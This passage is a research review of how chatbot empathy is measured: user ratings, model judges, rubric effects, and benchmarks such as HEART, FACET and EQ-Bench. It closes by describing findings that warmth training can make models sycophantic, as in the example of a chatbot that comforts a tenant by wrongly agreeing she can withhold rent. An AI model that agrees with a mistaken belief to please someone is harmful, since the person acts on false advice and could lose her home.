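For *SENSE-7*, Suh, Le and colleagues (2025) collected many more ratings from users. They recruited 109 employees of a large technology company, who had 695 conversations with one of four AI agents about things they actually needed help with. Some wanted help with writing, while others were in conflict with a boss or a friend. After each conversation, the users rated every reply from "very poor" to "very good" on seven dimensions, including whether the agent understood their feelings, understood their point of view and remembered what they had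 said. They could also mark empathy as irrelevant to a reply, and did so for more than half of the 6,997 turns.

Some ratings depended on things that nobody could have known from the transcript. One user marked replies down for not including videos, but had never asked for any. The same user typed "simple steps to adopt", meaning leadership skills, and got an answer about adopting a child. Another user was pleased by a routine disclaimer that some examples were simplified, taking it as a sign that the agent had considered the request from several angles.

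Some users also rated more generously than others overall. A statistical model that included the agent, the topic, the user's traits and attitudes, and whether any reply had been poor explained about 29% of the variation in ratings of whole conversations. Giving each user a personal baseline raised this to about 50%. A chatbot could therefore get a noticeably better average just because its raters were more generous.

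A single poor reply was associated with a conversation rating about two thirds of a point lower on the 5-point scale, after adjusting for the other factors. Suh and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to the poor reply, but users rated the replies and the whole conversation in one sitting, so someone who left annoyed may have marked down both. Conversations with a poor reply were also longer on average (11.7 turns, against 9.5), which gave them more chances to contain one.

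The researchers then asked GPT-4o to predict the users' ratings from the transcripts. Its predictions had a rank correlation of only .37 with the real ratings. It chose the right level 48.7% of the time, compared with 47% for always answering "very good". It was within one level 96% of the time, but always answering "good" would have been within one level 97% of the time, because 652 of the 672 conversations in this test were rated "neutral", "good" or "very good".

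GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might do better. But no judge can know that a user wanted videos if the user never mentioned them. The sample was also unusual, because it consisted of technology workers who mostly liked AI, and few were in serious distress.

The people who write supportive messages may be the least useful raters. In the Lend an Ear experiment, 968 participants comforted a model playing someone in trouble and then rated their own efforts. In 87% of these self-ratings, participants said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but the model judge gave only 9% of the conversations such a rating. The judge may have been too strict, since even experts agreed at only .43 on this question, but strictness wouldn't explain why the two sets of ratings were almost completely unrelated.

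### Different raters, different winners

Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Your Mileage May Vary*, found that people don't all rank chatbots in the same order, which makes individual standards matter more when comparing them. The researchers reanalysed more than 1,300 comparisons in which people chose the better of two replies to a personal dilemma, such as a relative asking for money when you are short of it yourself. The raters had also filled in a questionnaire about their own cognitive and affective empathy.

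Raters with high empathy ranked Llama 3 70B in the top two of nine models, though it came fifth overall. Raters with low empathy ranked Qwen1.5 110B in the top two. Raters described Llama as emotionally intelligent in 82% of its evaluations and Qwen in 58%, so the more empathetic raters seem to have given more weight to that quality.

The differences between countries are less convincing. Qwen's rank differed by up to seven places between British and American raters, but only 26 raters were American. The paper links the gap to higher empathy among the British raters, although the Americans scored higher in its table. Some groups also made too few comparisons to rank all nine models. Still, the split by empathy had about half the raters on each side, and it is a good reason to report who the raters were.

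### Can a model judge detect small differences?

In the Lend an Ear experiment, when the judge scored two conversations one point apart, people picked the higher-scored one only 51% of the time. Yet when the researchers used 150 people's choices to rank 150 conversations, the ranking correlated at .75 with the judge's scores and at .85 with Elo ratings from the judge's own pairwise choices.

Both results can be true because the conversations varied so much. The researchers picked three from each tenth of the judge's Elo ranking in each of five scenarios, so the sample ran evenly from the worst conversations to the best. Getting the overall order right is much easier in such a sample than among several good chatbots. If a group of chatbots varied only a quarter as much as these conversations, and people's choices were just as noisy, a correlation of .75 would shrink to about .27.

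People's agreement with the judge at large gaps may also be slightly overstated. The raw rates are 73% at a gap of 5 points and 93% at 10, but the curve the researchers fitted to all the choices gives 65% and 79%.

Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, found the same problem with a different instrument, an EPITOME classifier. Its cognitive empathy scores distinguished replies to emotional messages from replies to neutral ones for two of the three models tested. Jisun then wrote 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how specifically they showed understanding. The classifier did not reliably give the higher score to the reply that showed more understanding. A researcher who had run only the first test might have concluded that the classifier measured understanding, and then wrongly taken similar scores as proof that two chatbots understood people equally well.

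### Agreement between judges is not validity

*EMPATH* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) used a second judge, in case the first was wrong, in a safety test of emotional-support chatbots. A simulated user seeks help from the chatbot, and a judge scores the whole conversation on 19 metrics, such as detecting a crisis, giving suitable crisis contacts and avoiding manipulation. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were each tested with one conversation per metric, in Mexican Spanish.

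Two judges from different companies scored all 57 conversations from 1 to 10. Their scores were within one point of each other 93% of the time and correlated at .84. The correlation is better evidence than the 93% that the judges were responding to the same things. The first judge's scores were mostly between 8 and 10, so a second judge that gave every conversation a 9 would also have been within one point most of the time.

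But the judges may have been responding to the wrong things. Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant, "I hear how much pain you're carrying, and your feelings are completely valid." Two judges might both give this a 9 because it resembles the supportive writing they learned from. If the tenant finds it canned and would give it a 4, the judges agree but are both wrong by 5 points. Averaging their scores wouldn't help, because that only cancels errors that differ between judges. Chacón Sartori accepts this and describes the result as evidence of reliability, not validity.

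Adding more judges can't correct a preference they share either. A council of 20 language models had already ranked the replies to dilemmas that Wang and colleagues studied. The council put Qwen1.5 110B first, while people put Claude 3 Opus first.

Judges don't always agree with each other. When Jisun had two models score the same replies, their chance-corrected agreement was between .70 and .84 on affective empathy but between −.02 and .44 on cognitive empathy. An overall empathy score would have hidden this difference.

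Changing the judge's instructions can affect scores more than changing the judge. Chacón Sartori had the first judge score the conversations again with a stricter rubric, which replaced each 1-to-10 rating with five yes-or-no questions. One of the questions on crisis detection was whether the chatbot had asked about a plan, a timeline or access to means. The average score fell from 8.49 to 7.14, and scores on 10 of the 19 metrics fell by at least a point. The score on the metric that separates real empathy from manipulation fell from 6.3 to 3.3.

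| Model | Standard rubric | Strict rubric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 8.79 | 6.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.63 | 7.63 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.05 | 6.84 |

Chacón Sartori describes the difference as score inflation. But a stricter rubric will nearly always give lower scores, and no clinician scored these conversations to show which rubric was right. The change in which model ranked first is more worrying than the drop in scores, because both judges had put GPT-5.5 first under the standard rubric, and nobody could have told from their agreement that the result depended on the rubric.

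In a small check with people, two psychologists each said which of two chatbots' conversations they preferred. A model judge agreed with one of them 76% of the time and with the other 60%, while the psychologists agreed with each other in only 47% of 17 comparisons. That is about what chance would produce, so their agreement is not a useful standard for the judge. Chacón Sartori nevertheless treats the judge as having met the usual standard, which is to agree with experts as well as they agree with each other. The check also involved a chatbot from the company that employs Chacón Sartori, although none of the three models in the table came from there.

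### The same test, run again

In *EMPATH*, Chacón Sartori ran every conversation five times with the same instructions and the same character. Claude Opus 4.7, the steadiest of the three models overall, still scored anywhere from 2 to 10 for giving suitable crisis contacts.

Each run produced a new conversation, so the judge gave the 2 and the 10 to different texts. The model playing the user might have said something different, and Claude might have answered differently even to the same messages. Scoring one transcript many times would show how much of the spread comes from the judge.

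It hardly matters to users which part of the system varies, because a person in crisis gets only one of the possible conversations. The variation also means a single run can badly mislead researchers. GPT-5.5 scored 6 for detecting a crisis in the main test but averaged 9.4 over five more runs.

### Length and fluency

Long replies can get higher scores just because they contain more. When Jisun suppressed a pattern in Gemma's internal activity associated with recognising what someone is going through, the model judge's scores for cognitive empathy fell, but mostly because the replies had become shorter. The EPITOME classifier's scores fell even after an adjustment for length. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens of a reply, which protects it from padding but also makes it miss any insight that comes later.

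Users may care less about length than judges do. The four agents in *SENSE-7* had average reply lengths ranging from 651 to 1,827 characters, but Suh and colleagues found that length had no significant effect on users' ratings.

The simplest way to control for length is to limit it. In their first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues told the models to write between 100 and 150 words. This makes the comparison fairer, but it no longer tests the chatbot as people normally use it, with no length limit. A researcher can also check afterwards whether length changed. Coaching improved people's scores on Lend an Ear while their conversations stayed at around 200 words, so length can't explain the improvement. *EMPATH* instructs its judge to prefer a brief, skilful reply to a wordy one, but researchers would have to test whether it does, for instance by padding some replies with repetition and scoring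 them again.

Tests that compare very different replies are too easy to show whether raters can be trusted. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) found that judges agreed with people almost perfectly when one reply was empathetic and the other was short and neutral, but the judges might have been able to tell those replies apart by length alone.

Fluency is harder to control for. *EmplifAI* (2026), a study of Japanese medical conversations, examined the replies on which Gemini 2.5 Flash and human raters disagreed most. Gemini's explanations for its scores cited formality, accuracy and suitable advice, and described the replies as flawless. The human raters had looked for emotional validation and often hadn't found it. Gemini's explanations may not reflect how it arrived at its scores, but the pattern is consistent with it scoring polite, correct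 writing as empathetic. On another model's conversations, Gemini's empathy scores correlated fairly well with people's, at .61, so a judge that works on one chatbot may not work on another.

An editor could correct the grammar of human replies before anyone rates them. A language model shouldn't do the editing, because it might also add supportive phrases.

### Knowing that a machine wrote it

People's ratings of empathy depend partly on who they think wrote the text, even when the words are identical. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated medical advice as more empathetic when it was labeled as written by a human than when the label named an AI (*d* = .27) or a human working with an AI (*d* = .26). The average rating with the human label was higher than about 61% of the ratings with the AI label. The labels made no difference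 to how easy people thought the advice was to understand.

This effect is fairly small and doesn't always cancel the advantage of the AI's wording. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and still rated AI above human writers when they knew who had written each reply. But these raters were onlookers, so rating the AI highly had no consequences for them.

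Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked instead whose empathy people would choose. In three of their four studies, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI", read an actual reply from that source, and rated it. In the fourth study, participants described situations from their own lives and later received replies written for them.

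| Study | Participants | Chose the human | AI's lead in rated empathy (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Imagined situations | 152 | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2. Imagined situations, students | 196 | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| 3. Human replies selected for quality | 195 | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| 4. Participants' own situations | 148 | 58.4% | 0.26 |

The figure for Study 1 comes from a broader rating that also covered feeling comforted, validated and connected.

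People chose the human more often in every study, yet they rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was large in the first two studies, where five undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies, but small when crisis responders and other skilled writers wrote them, so the large lead was partly due to who wrote the human replies. The preference for humans was also modest. In the first and fourth studies, about a quarter of the participants chose the AI most of the time.

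The ratings, unlike the choices, may be skewed because people rated only replies from the source they had picked. In the fourth study, they therefore rated AI replies only for situations in which they had wanted an AI to respond. They might have been less impressed by AI replies in situations where they had wanted a human.

Perhaps people choose humans because human empathy takes effort, which shows people that they matter to the other person. The evidence for this is mixed. Participants rated replies as more empathetic when the replies seemed to have taken more effort, and in two studies this link was significantly stronger for human writers. But participants also thought that the AI had made more effort than the human writers. Wenger and colleagues note that some participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. General distrust of algorithms could also explain why people choose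 humans.

All the human replies came from strangers. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Cameron suggests that someone might accept a clumsier reply from a close friend because of who sent it. If so, the quality of the text would matter even less to the choice.

The ratings and the choices measure different things. Hiding the author is right for comparing the wording of two replies, but a study that aims to predict how the tenant will feel when she uses a chatbot has to tell her it is one, because in real life she will know. Neither kind of rating shows whether she would rather have talked to a person.

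### Checks for an empathy score

None of these studies makes its score trustworthy by itself, but together they suggest a set of checks that a research team could carry out before publishing one:

1. Name the people whose opinion the score should predict, and collect ratings from some of them. For a support chatbot, that means its users, even if experts agree better with each other.
2. Report the judge's ranking, its level and its leniency separately, as *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) does when comparing judges with clinicians. A judge that gives 5, 4 and 3 where clinicians give 4, 3 and 2 has the right order but is a point too generous.
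3. Test the judge on differences as small as the ones it will have to detect. "I'm so sorry, that must have been very hard for you" and "I'm so sorry he laughed when you were protecting her" are about equally long and warm, but only the second shows that the writer understood the tenant.
4. Score the same transcript several times, then run the whole conversation again several times. If scores vary as much as Claude's did for crisis contacts, with a standard deviation of 3 points, it takes 36 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to half a point.
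5. Repeat the scoring with a judge from another company and with a differently worded rubric. If the leading model changes, report a tie.
6. Match the replies for length and fluency, and collect one set of ratings with the author hidden and another with the author named.
7. Publish the smallest gap in scores that people notice, along with the results for different groups of raters. Without that, readers can't tell whether a one-point lead means anything, or to whom.

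## Do models that lead general benchmarks also lead on empathy?

Stronger models tend to score higher on empathy, but how much higher depends on the test. In 2026, GPT-5 came first in one comparison of emotional support and last or second to last in another. If the models that were best at maths and coding always gave the tenant the most empathetic replies, she could choose a chatbot from a general ranking and ignore even a trustworthy empathy score.

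### What a separate axis would look like

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) illustrates the problem using two maths tests, MATH and FrontierMath. If MATH scores predicted FrontierMath scores no better than scores on a history quiz, the two maths tests would probably reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks, and nothing specific to maths. By the same standard, empathy tests should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of general ability (discriminant validity).

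A correlation below 1 doesn't prove that two tests measure different things, because every test contains some random error:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that isn't random error. If an empathy test and a general test each had a reliability of 0.8 and measured the same ability, their scores would correlate at only about 0.8.

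A test's name is also weak evidence of what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests often correlated more with capability tests than with other safety tests. Overall scores can also hide differences. A bias test and a reasoning test correlated at .57, but giving each test its own ability score instead of a shared one noticeably improved predictions of how models would answer individual questions. The studies below that compare empathy with general ability use only overall scores, so they could miss such a difference.

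### The first EQ-Bench followed general ability

An early test of emotional intelligence failed on both counts. Paech (2023), in *EQ-Bench*, gave models 60 short dialogues full of tension and asked how strongly a character would feel each of four emotions. In one dialogue, an artist accuses a critic called Brandon of dissecting art like a corpse. The model rates how offended, empathetic, confident and dismissive Brandon would feel, and a formula rescales the ratings to add up to 10:

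score = 10 − sum of the differences from the reference answer

Suppose the rescaled ratings are 3, 0, 3.5 and 3.5, and the reference answer is 1, 0, 4 and 5. The differences add up to 4, so the score is 6.

Paech reported that EQ-Bench scores had a correlation of .97 with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions on many subjects, and .94 with Arena's ratings. The published scores of the 16 models tested on both EQ-Bench and MMLU do give .97. But their MMLU scores ranged from 27% to 86%, and almost any two sensible tests would score the weakest of these models below the strongest. Among the nine models that scored above 60% on MMLU, the correlation was still high, at .83.

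EQ-Bench correlated much less with SECEU, the emotion test whose format it adapted. Over the nine models with scores on both, the correlation was between .2 and .3. The exact figure is uncertain because two models' scores are swapped between the paper's tables. Paech blames SECEU's design, which placed some very weak models at or above the human average. That may be right, but EQ-Bench is probably measuring careful reading more than anything specific to emotion, since it correlates with a general exam much more than with SECEU.

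Paech counted EQ-Bench's correlation with MMLU as a success, because one aim was to find a quick proxy for broad intelligence. EQ-Bench asked models only to predict feelings, so it didn't test whether a model that understood someone's feelings would respond kindly.

### HEART puts people and models in the same conversation

*HEART* tests replies to 300 unfinished conversations from ESConv, a collection in which one crowd worker describes a stressful situation and another, with brief training, offers support. Each conversation stops where the person seeking support shows distress or asks for help, for example by saying "I feel like giving up." Three people from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians each wrote the next reply, as did at least 16 models. Replies had to be one to three sentences long.

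The scoring rubric has five dimensions:

| Dimension | What a good reply does |
|---|---|
| Human alignment | sounds like something a thoughtful person might say |
| Empathic responsiveness | acknowledges and validates the person's feelings |
| Attunement | picks up the details and mood of this conversation |
| Resonance | moves the conversation forward in a useful way |
| Task-following | addresses the person's goals and stays within safe limits |

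Human raters and model judges compared replies in pairs without knowing who had written them. The model judges used the rubric and didn't judge models from their own company. The human raters apparently worked without the rubric, although one diagram's caption says they used it.

In 1,125 comparisons, the model judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, and people agreed with each other 79.5% of the time. When five human raters had no clear consensus, agreement between models and people fell to 61.3%. When models and people disagreed, the models tended to choose warm but generic replies. The model judges also agreed with each other more (85.9%) than with people, so they probably share some preferences that people don't.

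When human raters compared a model's reply with a person's, they preferred the model's 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%; the rest were ties. GPT-5 ranked first with an Elo rating of 1612. "Best Human" ranked ninth of 18 entries with 1510. It seems to be the top-scoring of the three human replies to each conversation, so a typical contributor would presumably have ranked lower. The original ESConv replies ranked last with 1343.

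Scores on the five dimensions are not independent. Across the 18 entries, the published scores for human alignment and empathic responsiveness correlate at .99, so reporting both adds almost no information. Human alignment and task-following correlate less strongly, at .84.

Models also relied on fewer kinds of support than people did. The researchers had a model label each reply with any of 15 strategies, such as reframing a negative thought or offering hope. The gap in use between the most and least common strategies was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 points for the four model families. Part of this difference may come from pooling the replies of 12 people, because people with different habits would look varied as a group even if each repeated one or two favourite strategies.

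In 20 of the conversations, a language model had rewritten the person's messages to be angry, sceptical or resistant to help. Human responders were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance that had worked elsewhere. The leading models beat the human replies on the ordinary conversations but only matched them on these. *HEART* treats this result as exploratory, and with 20 conversations it could easily be luck. The paper also describes the Elo ratings as similar on both sets, which is hard to reconcile with models losing their lead.

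Hippocratic AI, a company that makes healthcare agents, co-wrote *HEART* with university researchers, and its own model, Polaris 4.0, came second, 8 points behind GPT-5. Raters didn't see who wrote each reply, so they couldn't knowingly favour Polaris, but the company helped choose the task, the rubric and the length limit. Very short replies suit voice agents, and *HEART* recommends Polaris for that use. An independent team should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on Polaris's ranking.

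### How much does HEART share with general intelligence?

*HEART* compares its Elo ratings with an index that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding. Across 15 models the correlation is .70, so the two scores share about half their variance (.70² = .49).

Gemini 3 Pro Preview and OpenAI's o3 both scored 65 on the index, but o3 led by 117 Elo points on support. GPT-4.1 mini also beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on support, despite scoring 42 on the index to Gemini's 60. *HEART* concludes that supportive dialogue is a separate ability from general reasoning.

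The published scores allow a closer look:

| Models included | Number | Correlation with the index |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | .70 |
| Index score below 55 | 9 | .86 |
| Index score of 55 or more | 6 | .16 |
| All except Google's Gemini models | 12 | .90 |

Among the weaker models, general ability predicts support very well, perhaps because a model has to follow a conversation reliably before its manner makes much difference. Among the six strongest models, the correlation almost disappears, which would matter a lot to somebody choosing between leading chatbots if it held up. But with only six models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.75 to .86, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. The six models also differ by only 11 points on the index, and a narrow range lowers a correlation even when the underlying relationship hasn't changed.

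The last row most weakens the claim that support is a separate ability. All three Gemini models did worse on support than their index scores would predict. Without them, the two rankings are nearly the same, and the correlation is .90 instead of .70. Dropping the points that fit worst easily raises a correlation, so the .90 is not a better estimate. But the difference does mean that most of the evidence for a separate ability comes from one company's models. Gemini may really be worse at support, or *HEART*'s set-up may have put it at a disadvantage.

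A difference in settings may be one reason the correlation is weak. *HEART* turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning. If the index scores came from models with reasoning switched on, the two columns describe the same models under different settings, which would weaken the correlation for a reason unrelated to empathy.

The .70 is close to the .68 rank correlation between SAGE and Arena over 11 models. These two results suggest that general ability and empathy scores overlap considerably, though they may still differ to a degree that nobody has yet measured precisely.

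### Do people upvote empathetic answers?

The same question applies to human writing, where a good answer might not be an empathetic one. In *Expecting Empathy*, Wang and Juan (2026) collected 28,239 posts from three Reddit communities about careers, business and personal finance, together with the top-ranked reply to each. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the empathy of every reply from 0 to 3.

The study focused mainly on 3,442 posts that combined a decision with distress, such as one from somebody losing sleep over two job offers. Replies to these posts averaged 0.47 for empathy, compared with 0.24 for replies to purely practical questions. But a reply's empathy was almost unrelated to its upvotes. The correlation was −.075, so empathy accounted for about half a per cent of the variation in upvotes.

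After Wang and Juan adjusted for reply length, community and post type, replies with more upvotes were slightly more empathetic. This gives little support to their suggestion that empathy compensates for weak advice, so that a reply with excellent advice needs less empathy. The small negative correlation before adjustment might come partly from differences between communities, since replies about personal finance were the least empathetic.

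Poor measurement would also produce a near-zero correlation, so this result is weak evidence that empathy and quality are separate. Claude gave 61% of these replies a 0 for empathy, which leaves little variation. Nobody checked its ratings against people's, and they correlated at only .23 with a simple keyword count. Upvotes also depend on how many people saw the thread, and they come mostly from onlookers. Keeping only the top reply to each post removed the bad answers, which were most likely to show whether empathy and quality go together.

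### FACET separates recognising a feeling from responding to it

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, gave nine models the FACET test, which has 480 items in both Chinese and English. Of these, 300 have a set answer. In some, the model has to pick out an emotion from a list of 62, sometimes one that the speaker is hiding. In one, a wife finds out that her husband is deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that the two of them are chatting so happily and asks whether she should keep out of the way. The correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In other items, the model has to predict a feeling, choose a tactful response or judge how serious a crisis is.

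For the remaining items, each model writes a reply to someone describing a problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the replies in pairs on five qualities: matching the person's emotion, understanding them, helping them explore the feeling, helping them manage it, and sounding natural. The table gives the average accuracy on the set-answer items and the overall Elo rating for the replies.

| Model | Accuracy, Chinese | Reply Elo, Chinese | Accuracy, English | Reply Elo, English |
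|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% | 1088 | 57.4% | 1041 |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% | 825 | 53.8% | 949 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.6% | 994 | 53.4% | 1079 |
| Grok 4 | 57.5% | 975 | 47.1% | 1089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.9% | 1054 | 44.0% | 1164 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% | 1252 | 49.7% | 1080 |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% | 1214 | 46.9% | 1263 |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.1% | 996 | 39.8% | 891 |
| GLM-4.5 | 46.7% | 997 | 43.7% | 1150 |

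GPT-5 came second on accuracy in both languages, but its replies ranked last in Chinese and second to last in English. Kimi K2 was below average on accuracy, but its replies ranked first in English. Across the nine models, accuracy and reply ratings correlated at −.25 in Chinese and −.08 in English. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to how these models' replies were rated, but nine models are too few to rule out a fairly strong correlation in either direction more generally.

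An example from Lv and colleagues shows how a model can recognise a feeling and still respond badly to it. A woman cooks an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a present, although he recently reminded a colleague about the birthday of the colleague's wife. Doubao's reply pointed out that he could remember someone else's occasion but not hers. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then offered ways to raise the matter with him and a list of optional solutions.

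Some of the approved answers are debatable, which weakens the comparison. The list of emotions includes annoyance, irritability and dissatisfaction as separate choices, and a model must match the experts' label exactly. In one item, a best man has seen the groom misbehaving, and the bride asks him whether he has noticed anything odd about the groom. The approved answer is to suggest postponing the wedding if her doubts persist. Telling her to talk to the groom first counts as wrong, though many tactful people would do that.

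*AttuneBench* (2026) found a similar gap with 11 models and 200 conversations. How well a model identified emotions was almost unrelated to how well it ranked possible replies, with correlations between −.06 and .03. The two scores for identifying emotions correlated at .61 and the two for ranking replies at .89, so the measures were not just noise. However, each observation in these correlations is one model's result on one conversation. Results from single conversations are noisy, so the models' averages over all 200 might show a stronger link.

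### Why is GPT-5 first in one test and near the bottom in the other?

*HEART* and FACET have three models in common. Elo ratings from different contests aren't on the same scale, so only the order within each column matters.

| Model | *HEART* | FACET, Chinese | FACET, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1612 | 825 | 949 |
| Kimi K2 | 1553 | 1214 | 1263 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1478 | 1088 | 1041 |

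Kimi K2 ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro on each of the tests, but GPT-5's ranking differs sharply between them. On FACET, GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2 and 11.5% of the Chinese ones, excluding draws.

Language explains little of this difference in rank. *HEART* is entirely in English, and GPT-5 also ranked below both other models in FACET's English version. FACET's English items might carry over some Chinese conventions, since its designers chose emotions relevant to Chinese expression, but that effect seems too small to move a model from first to eighth.

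The length of the replies is a more likely cause. In *HEART*, a prompt told the models to act as a supportive listener, acknowledge feelings and stop after three sentences. FACET allowed longer replies and penalised English ones of more than 300 words. In a three-sentence reply about the damp, GPT-5 has room to mention the laugh and ask about the tenant's daughter, but not to list solutions. Without the limit, it might list them too. *HEART* would then be measuring how well a model can support someone when its instructions keep it from listing solutions, while FACET would be measuring how it responds without those instructions.

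The choice of judge probably matters too. Lv and colleagues tested seven models as judges on replies that three psychology experts had labelled. Overall, GPT-5 agreed with the experts slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did (a kappa of .665 against .641). They chose Gemini partly because its agreement was steadier across the five qualities, and partly because it was much better at judging naturalness (.570 against .429), the quality on which GPT-5's replies did worst. Gemini was therefore the only judge and also one of the models being judged, but self-preference can't fully explain the rankings, since its own replies came third in Chinese and seventh in English.

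The rubrics also emphasize different things. FACET marks down stock phrases, lists and stiff wording. *HEART* has no dimension for formatting, and two of its five dimensions, resonance and task-following, reward useful next steps and staying within the supporter's role.

Comparing the dimensions separately reduces the contradiction. In *HEART*, GPT-5 scored highest for attunement and task-following but came only sixth for sounding human. In FACET's English version, it came second for helping people manage their feelings and last for sounding natural. GPT-5 therefore did better at useful support than at natural conversation in both tests, but this weakness lowered its overall result by different amounts. Differences between the rubrics can't fully explain the contradiction, because GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Kimi K2 in *HEART* even on sounding human.

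An experiment could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. Researchers could give GPT-5 and Kimi K2 the same conversations with and without the three-sentence limit, then have both sets of judges score all the replies. If GPT-5 fell behind only without the limit, length and format would explain the gap. If it fell behind only when Gemini scored the replies, the choice of judge would explain it. People who had asked for support should also rate the replies, because the judges might agree on a ranking that none of those people would choose.

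Until somebody does this, "the most empathetic model" has no clear meaning without a description of the task. Disagreement between empathy tests is also a bigger problem for a single empathy axis than a high correlation with general ability would be. A low correlation with a general index supports such an axis only if the empathy tests agree with each other, since a test that measured nothing would also have a low correlation.

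### Can training raise one empathy score and lower another?

Finished models differ in many ways at once, so testing a single model before and after training gives cleaner evidence than comparing different models. Huang and colleagues also tested Kardia-R1, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that another team had trained with a rubric for empathetic replies. Each cell shows the original model's score, then Kardia-R1's.

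| Judge | SAGE | EQ-Bench 3 | EMPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1 → 25.5 | 42.5 → 28.8 | 15.4 → 11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.6 → 26.7 | 43.4 → 24.0 | 16.0 → 12.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 31.9 → 63.5 | 32.1 → 24.2 | 23.0 → 11.8 |

Kardia-R1 improved on SAGE and got worse on the other two tests with every judge, so the choice of judge can't explain the pattern. The tests must reward different things, as RLVER's mixed results had already suggested. A developer would have reported a large gain in empathy using only SAGE, but a loss using only EMPA.

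CARE(R), the version trained with changing rubrics, improved on all three tests with every judge. Its results are also the best evidence that empathy scores can change independently of general ability. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge, its SAGE score was ten times the original model's, while its score on a set of 500 maths problems stayed at 73.6%. Its coding score rose slightly, from 49.1% to 51.4%.

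If SAGE only measured general ability, such a rise should have come with better maths, but the score moved separately from maths. However, the training rewarded replies that a model judge liked, so some of the rise may reflect a style that model judges tend to favour rather than greater empathy. People also preferred CARE(R), but by a much smaller margin.

### Newer models

EQ-Bench has changed a great deal since 2023. Its website describes the third version as a set of challenging role-plays, judged by a model and scored by comparing models in pairs. The leaderboard lists empathy beside other traits, including warmth, assertiveness and moralising. A model now has to handle a difficult conversation instead of just rating a character's emotions, so the old correlation of .97 with MMLU is weak evidence of how closely this version tracks MMLU.

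Huang and colleagues used it to score six leading models, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge:

| Model | EQ-Bench 3 score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.8 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 76.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 74.9 |

The gap between the top two is smaller than the usual variation between runs of the Qwen3 models in the same comparison, so they are effectively tied. This is a surprisingly good result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the oldest model in the table, which ranked below GPT-4o in *HEART*. It adds to the suspicion that Gemini's low rank there was partly due to the test. The judge was also one of the models compared, although it came only fourth by its own scoring.

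General rankings are more up to date than these comparisons. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index that *HEART* used, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second. That ranking is weak evidence of how the model would answer the tenant, because GPT-5 had the highest index score of the 15 models in *HEART*'s comparison and its replies still ranked near the bottom in FACET.

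## What happens to accuracy and safety when empathy rises?

CARE(R)'s empathy scores rose without any loss at maths, but maths problems don't test whether a model will comfort a worried person by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Suppose the law where the tenant lives doesn't let her withhold rent over repairs, and she writes, "I'm at the end of my tether. I can stop paying rent until he fixes the damp, can't I?" A chatbot tuned to be comforting might tell her that she can, and she could lose her home.

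To find out whether warmth causes such mistakes, researchers can train a model to be warmer and see what else changes. But the extra training might also change the model in ways unrelated to warmth, so the result depends heavily on what they compare the warmer model with.

### Five models trained to be warmer

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats donated by ChatGPT users. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o.

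They measured warmth with a score called SocioT, which uses GPT-2, an old language model, to estimate how likely a text is after different openings. In simplified form:

warmth = log P(text | "My friend said") − log P(text | "The stranger said")

Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer. But warmth in this sense is not quite empathy, since a reply could sound like a friend's while ignoring everything the tenant said. The first version of the study was titled *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The journal version dropped "empathetic" from the title and changed "makes" to "can".

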